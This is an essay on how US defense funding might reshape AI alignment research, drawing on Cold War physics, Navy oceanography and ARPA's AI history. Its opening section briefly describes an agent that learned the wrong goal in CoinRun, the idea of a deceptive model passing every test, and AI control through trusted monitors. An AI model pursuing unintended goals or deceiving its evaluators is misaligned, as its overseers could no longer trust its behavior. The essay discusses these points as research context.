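# How defense funding could redirect alignment research

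## Alignment research, its funders and the ways a funder shapes a science

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and on detecting when they do not. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some behavior and discouraging the rest, rather than by writing a goal into it, so it may learn a goal that fits the rewards but is not the one they intended.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent (an AI system that takes actions) to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end, and the agent became good at getting there. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. It had learned to reach the end of the level. Because the coin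 had always been there in training, even a perfect training score could not have revealed that the agent had learned the wrong goal. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) cites this experiment as one of the cases behind a larger worry that more capable systems, acting for longer without supervision, will pursue goals at odds with human interests.

### The main directions

AI control means limiting the harm a model can do even if training has left it with the wrong goals, for instance by having a weaker but trusted model check its actions. DARPA, the US defense agency for advanced research, uses "control" more broadly, to mean making systems reliably carry out human intent.

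Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior, especially from its internal workings. For the game-playing agent, that would mean finding out whether the network's computations track the coin or the wall. Many researchers think this research is necessary because a deceptive model could behave well in every test.

Evaluation measures what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Moving the coin was a small evaluation. Larger ones use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and red-teaming, in which testers act as malicious users.

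Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone deliberately attacks it. Researchers first specify the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The CoinRun agent failed without being attacked, so a system can be robust in this sense and still have the wrong goal.

Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. In one method, debate, a second system (often a copy of the first) challenges the first system's answer, and a person judges which side argued better. Researchers hope that judging the argument is easier than judging the answer.

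In value learning, an AI system infers what people want or value from their choices or corrections, instead of working toward a fixed goal. This raises the question of whose goals count, which the other research directions can often postpone. What the person or organization running a system wants it to do (operator intent) can differ from what other people affected by the system want.

Researchers in mathematical theory try to prove what a learning system or an idealized agent will do under stated assumptions, without testing any particular model. Some work on agent foundations, the study of idealized agents. Others look for ways to build systems that can be formally proved to behave safely.

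### Who pays for the work now

Philanthropy is the easiest part of alignment funding to count. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented the alignment method known as debate.

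The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the grantmaking platform Manifund, lists thirteen such funders. Their expected funding for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion, compared with roughly $570 million for 2025. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder passes it to another. The totals also include policy work and training programs, so alignment research itself gets less. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Moskovitz is also the source of $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor, recommended in its main 2026 round. A further $250 million is expected from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, which makes it hard to separate philanthropy from company money.

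Companies employ many of the researchers and own the most capable models, but they do not publish safety budgets, so outsiders rely on proxies such as staff numbers and computing power. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports a count by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who found roughly 373 people working full-time on safety out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4 percent, though there is no clear definition of who qualifies. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) recounts OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Counting publications does not help much either, because companies keep most of their work on improving frontier models private, so outsiders cannot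 calculate safety's share of the total.

Governments began funding alignment research later. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 compilation of funding and events in the field, lists $159 million in grants from the UK AI Security Institute, $74 million from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, $36.5 million from Canada, $20 million from the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million from Australia. It concludes from such figures that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, which is doubtful because the comparison leaves out donors' overall totals. The five amounts span several years and come to about $309 million, less than Coefficient reports committing in 2025 alone. Some public programs also have private backers. Manifund puts the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK institute runs, at over £27 million, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud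 business among its backers.

Most US government funding for AI is military. *AI-Military Integration Under President Trump* (Chaudhry, 2025) estimates that defense receives 20 to 50 times as much as other uses, depending on the method of counting. Until 2026, little of that money was labeled as alignment funding. DARPA's AI Forge program has changed this. Alignment research already has other powerful patrons, organizations that can influence the field's choices because it depends on their money.

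### How the present patrons steer

The broadest measurement of company influence covers AI research as a whole. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) checked the acknowledgments of about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences, most published between 2018 and 2022, for funders. The share of papers with company funding rose from under 2 percent in 2015 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent by 2022. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with no named funder.

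Other researchers build on company-funded work more than its volume would suggest. Whether the money caused this is less clear, since companies may back groups that were already strong. The correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas read that as 13.3 percent of the variance, but the usual measure is the square of the correlation, which is under 2 percent. Company-funded papers also concentrated their citations in slightly fewer fields: 77 percent went to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75 percent for other funded papers and 72 percent for unfunded ones. Company-funded papers cited one another slightly more than average, but publicly funded papers and unfunded papers each cited their own group even more.

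The research that companies choose to do themselves shows a funder's influence more clearly. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Work on human feedback, a category that includes scalable oversight, made up 39 percent of the papers, interpretability 24 percent, and safety by design, which includes formal proofs, 3 percent. None were on AI control or interactions between AI systems. Delaney and colleagues connect the pattern to incentives. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to embarrass the company that owns it. They expected research on safety by design and interactions between AI systems to move slowly unless governments, philanthropies or universities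 paid for it. The counts are more than two years old and leave out unpublished work, so they are better evidence of how a funder's interests influence the choice of topics than of what companies study today.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tilt in a larger sample of 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while their attention to bias declined. Both groups neglected high-stakes deployment issues such as medical use, persuasion and misinformation, which were the subject of 6 percent of university papers and 4 percent of company papers.

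Philanthropists have also shaped the field. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that Open Philanthropy gave $25.4 million between 2021 and 2023 to Redwood Research, the nonprofit that developed the AI control agenda, while the three companies were publishing nothing on control. It also describes donors losing interest in agent foundations after 2020, once large neural networks had made abstract theory look less relevant. Interpretability is a less clear case of research following money. The compilation itemizes only about $1 million in grants for it, yet papers on its mechanistic branch, which reconstructs a network's internal computations, rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Company salaries, which do not appear in lists of grants, probably explain part of that growth.

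Alignment research has always had patrons, so there is no neutral baseline for judging the effect of defense money. The fair comparison is with money from companies that need usable products and from a few donors with strong views about which risks matter most.

### Four channels of influence

A funder most obviously influences which problems people work on. In 2026 Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute where the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation.

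Funders also shape a field's methods and measures of success, though less visibly. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asks funders to allow for the higher cost of research with human participants. If they don't, a fixed grant pays for more automated tests of models than studies of the people who use them, and the field can drift toward cheaper evidence without anyone deciding that it is better.

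Funders also affect how openly researchers can share their work. Strauss and colleagues report that companies that give academics access to their systems typically require them to get approval before publishing. A government can impose stronger limits by classifying information, which legally restricts it to people with government clearance.

Finally, a funder shapes a science by influencing who takes part. Manifund notes that Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research instead of open applications. This favors people its staff already know of. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analyzed 6,442 papers on AI safety and on AI ethics, the neighboring field concerned with bias, fairness and accountability. It found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, so a funder that recruits through one will seldom meet researchers from the other.

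A funder can use one of these channels without the others. It may choose the problem but leave publication unrestricted, or accept a researcher's own problem but restrict who works on it.

### The Pentagon's research categories

The US Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025, sorts research spending by how close the work is to a usable system. Category 6.1, basic research, covers the pursuit of knowledge without a specific application in mind. Category 6.2, applied research, covers work toward a recognized military need. Category 6.3, advanced technology development, covers building components and prototypes and testing them in field experiments or simulations. Higher numbers cover the later stages of turning a prototype into equipment. DARPA funds work in all three research categories.

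Interpretability research could fall into any of the three Defense Department research categories. A theory of how neural networks store concepts would be basic research (6.1). A tool for finding hidden triggers that an enemy had planted in an image-recognition model would be applied research (6.2), and trying that tool on a drone at a test range would be advanced technology development (6.3).

The category also affects how openly results are shared. Since a 2010 Pentagon memorandum, the department has generally treated 6.1 contracts and grants, and 6.2 work on university campuses, as fundamental research. US policy uses that term for research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share without restriction. Work in 6.3 has no such presumption. Two programs with the same title and budget can therefore produce very different amounts of publicly available research.

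### Share and absolute size

Historians of physics still dispute whether military funding "distorts" a science. Without settling that dispute, we can ask the narrower question of which research directions grow or shrink as a share of the field, and which grow or shrink in absolute size.

A research direction can receive more money while its share of the field's funding falls. Suppose the field spends A each year, of which a goes to one direction, and defense adds D, of which d goes to the same direction. That direction's share rises only if d/D is larger than a/A. For example, suppose a field spends $2 billion a year, of which $20 million, or 1 percent, goes to value learning. If defense adds $200 million and puts $1 million of it into value learning, that direction's funding grows to $21 million, but its share falls to about 0.95 percent.

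Coefficient reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, so a research direction is most likely to shrink outright by losing researchers. A new funder that hires from this limited pool can empty a direction even if nobody cuts its budget, which is a reason to count researchers as well as dollars. Other funders may also react. Delaney and colleagues advise funders to consider what companies are likely to study and to fund different work. A philanthropy that applied the same reasoning to defense would move its money toward research the military neglects. Any estimate of what would have happened without the defense money has to account for such reactions.

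Defense funding could most easily redirect small research areas. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that accept correction from people. Its first round, in 2026, distributed $132,000 among eight of more than 100 applicants. A single defense grant of $1 million would be more than seven times the size of that round, but only about 0.05 percent of what Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give this year.

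## Physics and oceanography under American military funding

Before the Second World War, American physicists got most of their research money from universities, private foundations and companies. During the war the government paid them to build radar and the atomic bomb, and afterward the armed forces kept paying. Physics was by then an established science with its own standards, so it should have been harder to redirect than a small area such as corrigibility.

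### Forman's argument

In 1987 the historian Paul Forman published *Behind Quantum Electronics*, an article on national security as the basis of American physics between 1940 and 1960, which begins with the scale of the funding. Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, said in a lecture that US spending on basic physics research grew 25-fold in 15 years, starting just before the Second World War.

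According to Forman, defense agencies supplied 96 percent of the funds for basic physics research at universities in 1949. Their share rose to 98 percent by 1954, even though Congress had created the National Science Foundation in 1950 as a civilian source of research money.

These percentages cover only open-ended academic research in physics, not teaching, company laboratories or the other sciences. They also count the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) as a defense agency. The AEC was nominally civilian but ran the nuclear weapons complex, and it paid for most of the large particle accelerators. The 96 percent therefore includes a Berkeley physicist studying new particles as well as one working on radar waves for the Navy.

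Forman also argued that the content of physics had changed, which funding shares alone can't show. He thought physicists had turned toward devices and techniques, and toward controlling atoms and radiation more than understanding them. His main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the maser and the laser.

Most of these physicists believed they were still free. They picked their own problems, and many thought they were using military money for scientific ends. Forman considered this an illusion. In a line that Kaiser quotes, he wrote that physicists "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had", while their patrons valued it only as an instrument. This is the hardest part of the argument to test, because if physicists were deceiving themselves, their statements that they felt free are no evidence against Forman's claim.

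Stuart Leslie's 1993 book examined military funding at MIT and Stanford. *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) quotes him as saying that the armed services added huge sums for applied and classified research to their existing contracts and set up entire laboratories for universities to manage. MIT got Lincoln Laboratory for air defense, Berkeley got Livermore for nuclear weapons, and Stanford got an Applied Electronics Laboratory for military communications and countermeasures. Leslie concluded that in many disciplines the military "set the paradigm for postwar American science". A laboratory can influence a university's research for longer than a grant can, because it has permanent staff to replace and students to train.

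### The maser and the laser

A maser amplifies or generates microwaves, and a laser does the same with light. Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light* traces both to a wartime radar problem. Shorter radar waves give finer detail from smaller equipment, but when American scientists shortened them from 3 centimeters to 1.25, the range unexpectedly dropped from 75 miles or more to about 15. Water vapor in the air seemed to be absorbing the beam, so the military urgently needed to know how molecules absorb microwaves.

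After the war, physicists bought surplus radar parts cheaply and used them to measure how one molecule after another absorbed microwaves. One pioneer of this field, microwave spectroscopy, knew of only one paper on it from before the war and at least 100 by 1948. The spectroscopists soon wanted wavelengths of about a millimeter or less, which most molecules absorb more strongly. The military services also wanted millimeter waves, to fit radar into tanks, submarines and missiles.

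Charles Townes had designed radar bombing systems during the war and by 1951 directed the Columbia Radiation Laboratory. The Joint Services Electronics Program, which the military had started in 1946 to keep its wartime radar laboratories going, supported the laboratory. In 1950 the Office of Naval Research asked Townes to bring together a group of experts on generating millimeter waves. Electron tubes small enough to produce these waves were very hard to build, and they overheated. Early on the day of a meeting in Washington in April 1951, Townes sat on a park bench and thought of a way to get the waves from molecules instead.

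The idea relied on an effect that Albert Einstein had described in 1917. When radiation of the right wavelength reaches an excited molecule (one that holds extra energy), the molecule can release that energy as more radiation of the same wavelength. An ordinary gas absorbs more radiation than it releases this way, because most of its molecules are unexcited. To amplify the radiation, the excited molecules have to outnumber the others. Two Harvard physicists had managed this in a crystal the year before, with no device in mind. Even then the gain is small, so Townes borrowed the metal cavity from radar engineering. A cavity of exactly the right size would reflect the waves back through the molecules repeatedly, strengthening them with each pass.

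Townes planned to send a beam of ammonia through an uneven electric field, which would push the unexcited molecules aside and let the excited ones continue into the cavity. The first design used a heavy form of ammonia that emits at 0.5 millimeters, close to the wavelength the Navy wanted. Calculations then showed that such a small cavity would hold energy poorly. The group switched to ordinary ammonia, which emits at 1.25 centimeters, where good detectors were already on sale. Good generators were also on sale at that wavelength, so the services did not need another one. Townes had put the military goal aside to show that the principle worked. His graduate student James Gordon got the device to amplify microwaves at the end of 1953 and to generate them by April 1954, with an output of about a hundredth of a microwatt.

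The maser was of little use to radar designers as a generator, but it turned out to be an exceptionally quiet amplifier. Scientists used it for radio astronomy, satellite communications and tests of special relativity. Competing amplifiers, which were a little noisier but tougher and easier to run, took over most other uses.

The services themselves proposed the next step to physicists. According to *The Birth of the Laser* (Bromberg, 1988), a staff member of the Air Force's research office visited Columbia early in 1957 to suggest masers at much shorter wavelengths. That September Townes worked out that the required surplus of excited atoms hardly depended on the wavelength, so physicists could skip the millimeter range and go straight to visible light. Townes and Arthur Schawlow of Bell Laboratories published a design in 1958, and the Air Force agreed to fund Townes's version within about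 two months of the application.

ARPA, founded in 1958 and later renamed DARPA, was more generous and more secretive. Gordon Gould, a Columbia graduate student who had arrived at a similar design and named it the laser, took it to a small company called TRG. The company asked ARPA for $300,000 to try Gould's ideas one at a time. ARPA, which was interested in beam weapons and missile defense, awarded $999,000 so that TRG could try them all at once, and classified the project. Gould had belonged to a Marxist study group during the war and could not get a security clearance, so he could only advise the project from outside.

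Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960 at Hughes Research Laboratories, outside both contracts. The company paid for the work, and he used a kind of ruby that Schawlow had rejected. But Hughes was a defense contractor, and Maiman had just designed a ruby maser for the Army. At a 1959 conference that Townes had organized at the Navy's request, he had also learned where the rival groups were stuck. Tracing only the funding of the winning device would therefore miss most of the military's part in it. Defense Department spending on external laser research rose from about $1.5 million in 1960 to about $20 million in fiscal 1963. Physics Today's *How the military responded to the laser* quotes an observer of the time who found that nearly every agency in the three services was funding this research or talking about it.

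Physicists would probably have invented the maser without Columbia's military contract. Joseph Weber, a graduate student in Washington, described a similar amplifier at a conference in 1952, and two Soviet physicists, Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov, shared the 1964 Nobel Prize with Townes. The invention is harder to imagine at that date without wartime radar. Weber had worked on radar countermeasures as a Navy engineer, and Townes combined molecular physics with electronics because radar had required both.

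### Kevles's reply

In 1990 the historian Daniel Kevles answered Forman in *Cold war and hot physics*. Kevles agrees that defense agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science from 1945 to 1957, but he disagrees with Forman about what follows from that.

One of Kevles's objections is that physicists helped to set the agenda. They came out of the war with enormous prestige. From 1951 a Science Advisory Committee gave them a route to the White House, and through it they helped speed up the missile program. Townes spent two years from 1959 as research director of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advised ARPA, out of a strong sense of national service. If physicists helped decide what the military should pay for, and believed in the cause, it makes little sense to describe them as victims of their patron.

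The other objection is that the word "distortion" assumes a natural course that physics would otherwise have taken, and Kevles denies that there was one. Physicists have always worked on what their circumstances made possible and interesting. Nineteenth-century physicists developed thermodynamics partly to understand steam engines, and few people would call thermodynamics a distortion. On this view, military funding produced a different physics than another patron would have, and historians have no basis for calling either the true version.

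Military-funded physics was also very successful by most ordinary measures. Kevles describes a field that flourished and diversified. Research grew in areas with little military use, such as particle physics, as well as in areas with a great deal, such as microelectronics. No other patron was offering comparable sums, so without military funding there might have been much less physics.

### Testing the two positions

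Kevles is right that physics had no natural course to depart from, but Forman's claim does not need one. We can compare physics under the military with physics under a specific alternative patron, such as the National Science Foundation distributing the same money, and ask which problems would have gained or lost support. "Distortion" then means the difference between two possible histories, which is hard to establish because only one of them happened.

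Forman and Kevles also disagree partly because Forman's claim that physics turned toward devices is mostly about shares of the budget, while Kevles's claim that physics flourished is mostly about absolute size. Both claims can be true of the same budget. With 25 times as much money as before the war, physicists could have cut the share they spent on questions with no foreseeable use by three quarters and still spent about six times as much on them.

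The accelerators show how this could happen. According to Kaiser's lecture slides, *Cold War Classroom* (2020), the AEC's scientific advisers told it in 1948 that physics needed only one new accelerator of the largest class. The AEC built two, to protect physicists' morale. According to an internal memo of 1951, if five people made an effective team, the AEC should build one accelerator for every five available nuclear physicists who were keen to use one, as long as the international situation stayed roughly the same. Physicists got their accelerators, and by 1952 they were joking that someone found a new particle every month.

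The AEC wanted a reserve of trained people, and in 1953 three quarters of the physicists who had completed doctorates with its support went to work for it. This supports Forman's view of the patron's motives, but not the view that the physics was less fundamental, since a new particle is the same discovery whatever the reason for building the accelerator. The 1948 decision also complicates Kevles's picture of physicists steering the program, because the AEC overruled its advisers, although it did so by giving physics more than they had asked for.

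A second test looks at individual physicists. Bromberg's *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) examines the papers of scientists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields that supporters of the distortion thesis cite most. The people who built military devices were also working on foundational questions at the time. Bromberg's main case, Marlan Scully, worked extensively on the foundations of quantum theory, and his applied and basic research informed each other. This is strong evidence against the idea that a physicist had to choose between devices and fundamentals, but a study built around one very productive physicist is weaker evidence about how thousands of others divided their time.

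Forman's critics have also pointed out that a patron can choose the question without getting the answer it wants. *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War* (Heyck and Kaiser, 2010) introduces a set of studies by younger historians and concludes that the source and scale of the money "did not determine the outcomes of research". In one example, researchers on a military-funded project interviewed Soviet refugees and found the Soviet system more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. In another, peace researchers and evolutionary biologists used game theory, which analysts had developed to study war. These cases count against the crude view that funding determines results. They leave Forman's central claim about topics mostly intact, since funders still chose to pay for research on Soviet society and the strategy of war.

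A weaker version of Forman's thesis holds up, in which the military's needs changed the mix of problems physicists worked on. The strong version, in which military money drew them away from fundamental questions, does not fit the particle physicists or Scully. The maser is a good example of the change in mix, because its question, its tools and its inventor's training all came from radar. The size of the change is unknown. Economists have since found ways to measure the effects of research funding, but they depend on comparing similar fields or places that received different amounts, and few such comparisons are possible when one group of agencies supplies 98 percent of the money.

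### Quantum mechanics in the classroom

Kaiser's research avoids some of this difficulty by looking at how universities taught quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and smaller particles. Courses with the same title differed from one university to the next. The theory gives only the probabilities of the possible results of a measurement, and physicists have never agreed on what this means. For example, they disagree about whether an electron has a definite position before anyone measures it.

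In the 1930s American teachers treated the interpretation of quantum mechanics as part of the subject. Kaiser (2020), in *Quantum Legacies*, finds that it took up nearly 20 percent of the lecture notes for the most famous course, J. Robert Oppenheimer's at Berkeley. At Caltech, students kept a shared notebook of their oral exam questions. Before the war, examiners asked about the nature of observation in quantum mechanics. By 1953 a student was complaining that studying paradoxes had been no use, because the examiners had asked only for standard calculations.

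Two of Oppenheimer's former students wrote quantum mechanics textbooks that gave teachers a choice between emphasizing calculation and emphasizing concepts. Leonard Schiff's, from 1949, introduces the theory's main equation on page 21 and is full of problems to calculate. David Bohm's, from 1951, opens with chapters on conceptual puzzles and reaches the equation on page 191. Reviewers praised both, but Schiff's became the standard text and went through three editions, while no publisher reissued Bohm's in his lifetime. Large classes favored Schiff's book, but Bohm's political troubles may also have affected the outcome. He refused to name names to a congressional committee looking for communists in the atomic bomb project, and lost a post at Princeton within months of his book's publication.

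For better evidence, Kaiser collected lecture notes from first-year graduate courses taught across the country in the mid-1950s and found out how many students took each one. Courses that Kaiser classed as philosophical in approach averaged 12.7 students and gave 12.8 percent of their material to interpretation. Those classed as pragmatic averaged 39.3 students and gave it 2.6 percent. Because Kaiser grouped the courses by style, a gap in interpretive material was bound to appear, so the difference in class size is more informative. In the lecture, Kaiser cautions against relying too heavily on the exact numbers.

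Class size would matter because a teacher can discuss what a theory means with a dozen students and read their essays. With a hundred, as at Berkeley and MIT, it is much easier to set calculations. Stanford's physicists at one point turned to true-or-false questions for their general exam.

Kaiser also checks rival explanations for the change. Physicists had not solved the puzzles, which remained a subject of active research outside the United States. War work had not turned every physicist into a pragmatist, either. Kaiser's best counterexample is Lothar Nordheim, who directed the physics division at the Oak Ridge atomic laboratory after the war and joined the secret hydrogen bomb project in late 1950. In the spring of 1950, Nordheim was teaching a dozen students at Duke and began with how quantum mechanics affects the idea of cause and effect. Richard Feynman and Hans Bethe, who had also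 worked on nuclear weapons, taught larger classes and gave such questions little time. Employers do not seem to have caused the change either, since the style of a department's course did not predict where its students found jobs.

This is good evidence that military patronage did not directly affect what teachers said in class. Nordheim and Bethe had similar ties to weapons work but taught the subject differently. It does not rule out an effect of money, because the test of employers used students' later jobs, not their departments' contract income. Berkeley and MIT, which had some of the largest classes, also managed two of the laboratories on Leslie's list. Comparing departments with equal military income but different class sizes would better separate the effects of money and class size.

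Comparisons with other countries help a little in separating the effects of class size from those of military funding. Kaiser reports that Western European universities had little enrollment pressure after the war and that their textbooks kept long sections on philosophy. Enrollments in Canada and Britain rose much as they did in America, and their textbooks were also similar to American ones. The Canadian case favors class size as the explanation, because Canadian physicists did not depend on Pentagon contracts. The British case is less useful, because Britain had a large military research program of its own.

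The textbooks also changed when the boom ended. American physicists published 33 graduate textbooks on quantum mechanics between 1949 and 1978, containing 6,261 problems. Only about 10 percent of the problems required students to explain anything in words. After enrollments collapsed around 1970, the proportion in new books rose to almost half. Stanford admitted 37 new graduate students in 1969 and 16 in 1972. Essay and short-answer questions made up 40 percent of its revised exam in 1972, nearly double their earlier share. But military support was falling too, and the Pentagon's own auditors concluded in 1969 that paying for open-ended physics had been a bad investment. Either falling enrollments or falling military support could therefore explain the changes of the 1970s. The main evidence for separating the two causes is the comparison between classrooms in the 1950s.

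Class size was partly a result of defense policy. The number of physics doctorates grew about twice as fast after the war as the number in all fields combined. Officials spoke of physicists as a war commodity to stockpile, like rubber or tin. Politicians and journalists concluded from a 1955 study, secretly backed by the CIA, that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many engineers and applied scientists as the United States. Kaiser reexamined the data and found that the category included agriculture and health but left out physics, chemistry and mathematics. With the right fields included, the two countries were about level. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which put $1 billion into higher education in fields it considered useful for defense.

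The act of 1958 came too late to explain the crowded classrooms of the mid-1950s, which owed more to veterans studying at government expense and to the general demand for physicists. But it is plausible that fear of the Soviet Union led the government to pay for more physicists, which made classes larger and left less room for questions about what the theory meant. Teachers could have dropped those questions even if nobody at the Pentagon objected to them. Kaiser calls Forman's account "dollar determinism" because it leaves out steps like these between the money and the ideas. With the steps included, patronage is still a cause, but a less direct one. For alignment research, this means a program to train many new researchers quickly could change the field as much as a list of approved topics.

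Women's share of American undergraduate physics degrees also fell during the boom, from about 16 percent in the 1930s to 4 percent in the 1950s. Kaiser suspects the Cold War was partly responsible, though the figures alone cannot separate its effect from that of the pressure on women to stay at home after the war.

In the 1950s, the same expansion led Berkeley to let go of Roland Good, a young theorist working on the foundations of quantum field theory. The department was satisfied with his research and teaching, but Kaiser found in the archives that it complained his topic did not yield enough manageable thesis problems for its more than 200 graduate students.

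### The Navy and the ocean

Naomi Oreskes's *Science on a Mission* (2021) applies Forman's question to oceanography, a smaller science with one dominant patron. After the war, the US Navy needed to hide its submarines and find Soviet ones, and it paid for most of American oceanographers' deep-sea work. In their review, Watkins and Ohnesorge sort the book's cases by the kind of influence the Navy had.

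The Navy advanced the study of deep ocean circulation because it needed to hunt submarines with sonar. Sonar finds objects by sound, which bends where the water temperature changes. The temperature changes most sharply in the thermocline, a layer between the warm surface water and the cold water below. Sonar operators kept encountering its effects, so the Navy paid oceanographers to explain it. One result was the Stommel–Arons model, an influential theory of how water moves through the deep ocean. Oreskes argues that the Navy's practical problem drew oceanographers' attention to a part of the ocean that almost everyone else had ignored, so the Navy did more than fund research they already had in mind.

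Marine biology was neglected because most of it had no place in the Navy's mission. This became a problem when oceanographers proposed to track the warming of the sea by sending loud sounds across whole ocean basins and timing their arrival. The public wanted to know whether the noise would harm whales and other marine mammals, but scientists had hardly studied the question and had to investigate it before they could go ahead. The lack of research also suited the Navy, because studies might have shown that its own equipment was harming sea life. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* gives another example of the neglect. Nobody photographed a live giant squid underwater until 2004, though the article suggests it could have happened much sooner.

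This evidence has the same weakness as Forman's. Without the Navy there might have been far fewer research ships and no Alvin, a submersible that the Navy paid for with underwater warfare and rescue in mind and that scientists later used for basic research. Marine biologists might then have had a larger share of a much smaller field. The whale case is stronger evidence than the squid case, because other people needed an answer to a specific question that the main patron had no reason to ask.

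Oreskes also has evidence on whether scientists knew they were being steered. She argues that oceanographers often took on work that the Navy needed and later described it as pure curiosity, or "painted white". They liked to say that they had "painted their projects blue", meaning that they had invented a naval purpose for research they wanted to do anyway, but she argues that this was less common. Watkins and Ohnesorge list several possible reasons why scientists painted their work white, including self-deception and a sincere belief in the Navy's cause. Forman said something similar about physicists, but Oreskes can check the later accounts against documents from the time. Some scientists at Woods Hole, a leading oceanographic institution in Massachusetts, did object at the time, and rebelled against management because they thought the Navy had too much say over the institution's priorities.

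Secrecy did its clearest damage in the study of the sea floor. The Navy wanted detailed depth measurements for its submarines and did not want the Soviet Union to have them, so it classified much of the data. Only US citizens could get clearance. At the time, geologists were arguing over whether the continents move, and much of the evidence lay under the sea. Oreskes concludes that the secrecy hindered acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of slowly moving plates, because those who had seen the data could not discuss it with the geologists they needed to persuade. Geologists accepted the theory in the late 1960s, and nobody knows how much sooner they would have done so if the data had been open.

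Oceanographers found a partial way around the rules, as some mathematicians who worked on codes later would. They published sea-floor maps they had "degraded", or redrawn at a coarser resolution. A geologist without clearance could see the overall shape of the ocean bottom but could not check the measurements behind it.

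## Artificial intelligence and speech recognition under ARPA

The US Navy needed much the same things from oceanographers for decades. AI researchers also depended mainly on one military agency, ARPA, but its managers changed their minds several times between the 1960s and the 1990s about how to fund research.

Private money paid for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, and companies paid for their own staff to attend. The Air Force and the Navy then funded small projects at Carnegie Tech (later Carnegie Mellon University) and MIT. IBM had taken part at Dartmouth, but an internal IBM report of about 1960 opposed broad support for AI, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing. ARPA had few competing funders when it entered the field.

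### Licklider's office

In 1962 ARPA opened an Information Processing Techniques Office under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who thought AI would be central to command and control, the systems through which commanders follow events and direct their forces. This military purpose was so broad that it ruled out very little research. The historians Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill, quoted by the National Research Council, list problem solving, language processing, pattern recognition, theorem proving and graphics among the subjects the office supported.

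Licklider's motto was "Fund people, not projects!" ARPA followed it by making large, long-term grants to a few laboratories, especially those at MIT, Carnegie Tech and Stanford. Project MAC, an MIT program on letting many people share one computer, had about $2.3 million a year. Each year it spent roughly a third of that, about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant, on AI, with few specific objectives.

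*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, by the sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024), traces what followed through 45 interviews, archives and a count of 90,000 papers. In it, Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems (programs that reason from rules supplied by human specialists), recalls that in the early 1970s, 20 or 30 of the agency's researchers would meet for a few days and help it plan its next year or two of projects. He also describes an "in" group of a few founders and their students, and an "out" group. Researchers in the "in" group could study almost anything, but it was hard to join without having trained in the right place.

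ARPA did little to check the results. Program managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, and grantees avoided embarrassing one another in front of them, so managers watched for nervous speakers instead. The rival schools of AI also had no agreed way to settle their disputes. Some researchers treated intelligence as formal logic, some imitated the way people solve problems, and a few built networks loosely modeled on brain cells. Most demonstrated their programs on small puzzles, and success there seldom carried over to larger problems.

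Koch and Peterson conclude that the field stagnated under this arrangement because there was little agreement about which methods worked. The National Research Council calls the same period a golden age because it counts doctoral graduates, lasting laboratories and techniques that reached products decades later. Licklider's approach did very well by that measure, and it suited a funder that could wait 20 years for something useful.

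### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969, as public anger over the Vietnam War spread to military influence on universities, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a "direct and apparent" relationship to a specific military function. Congress softened this to a potential relationship a year later, but ARPA (renamed DARPA in 1972) still had to defend AI as useful to the armed forces.

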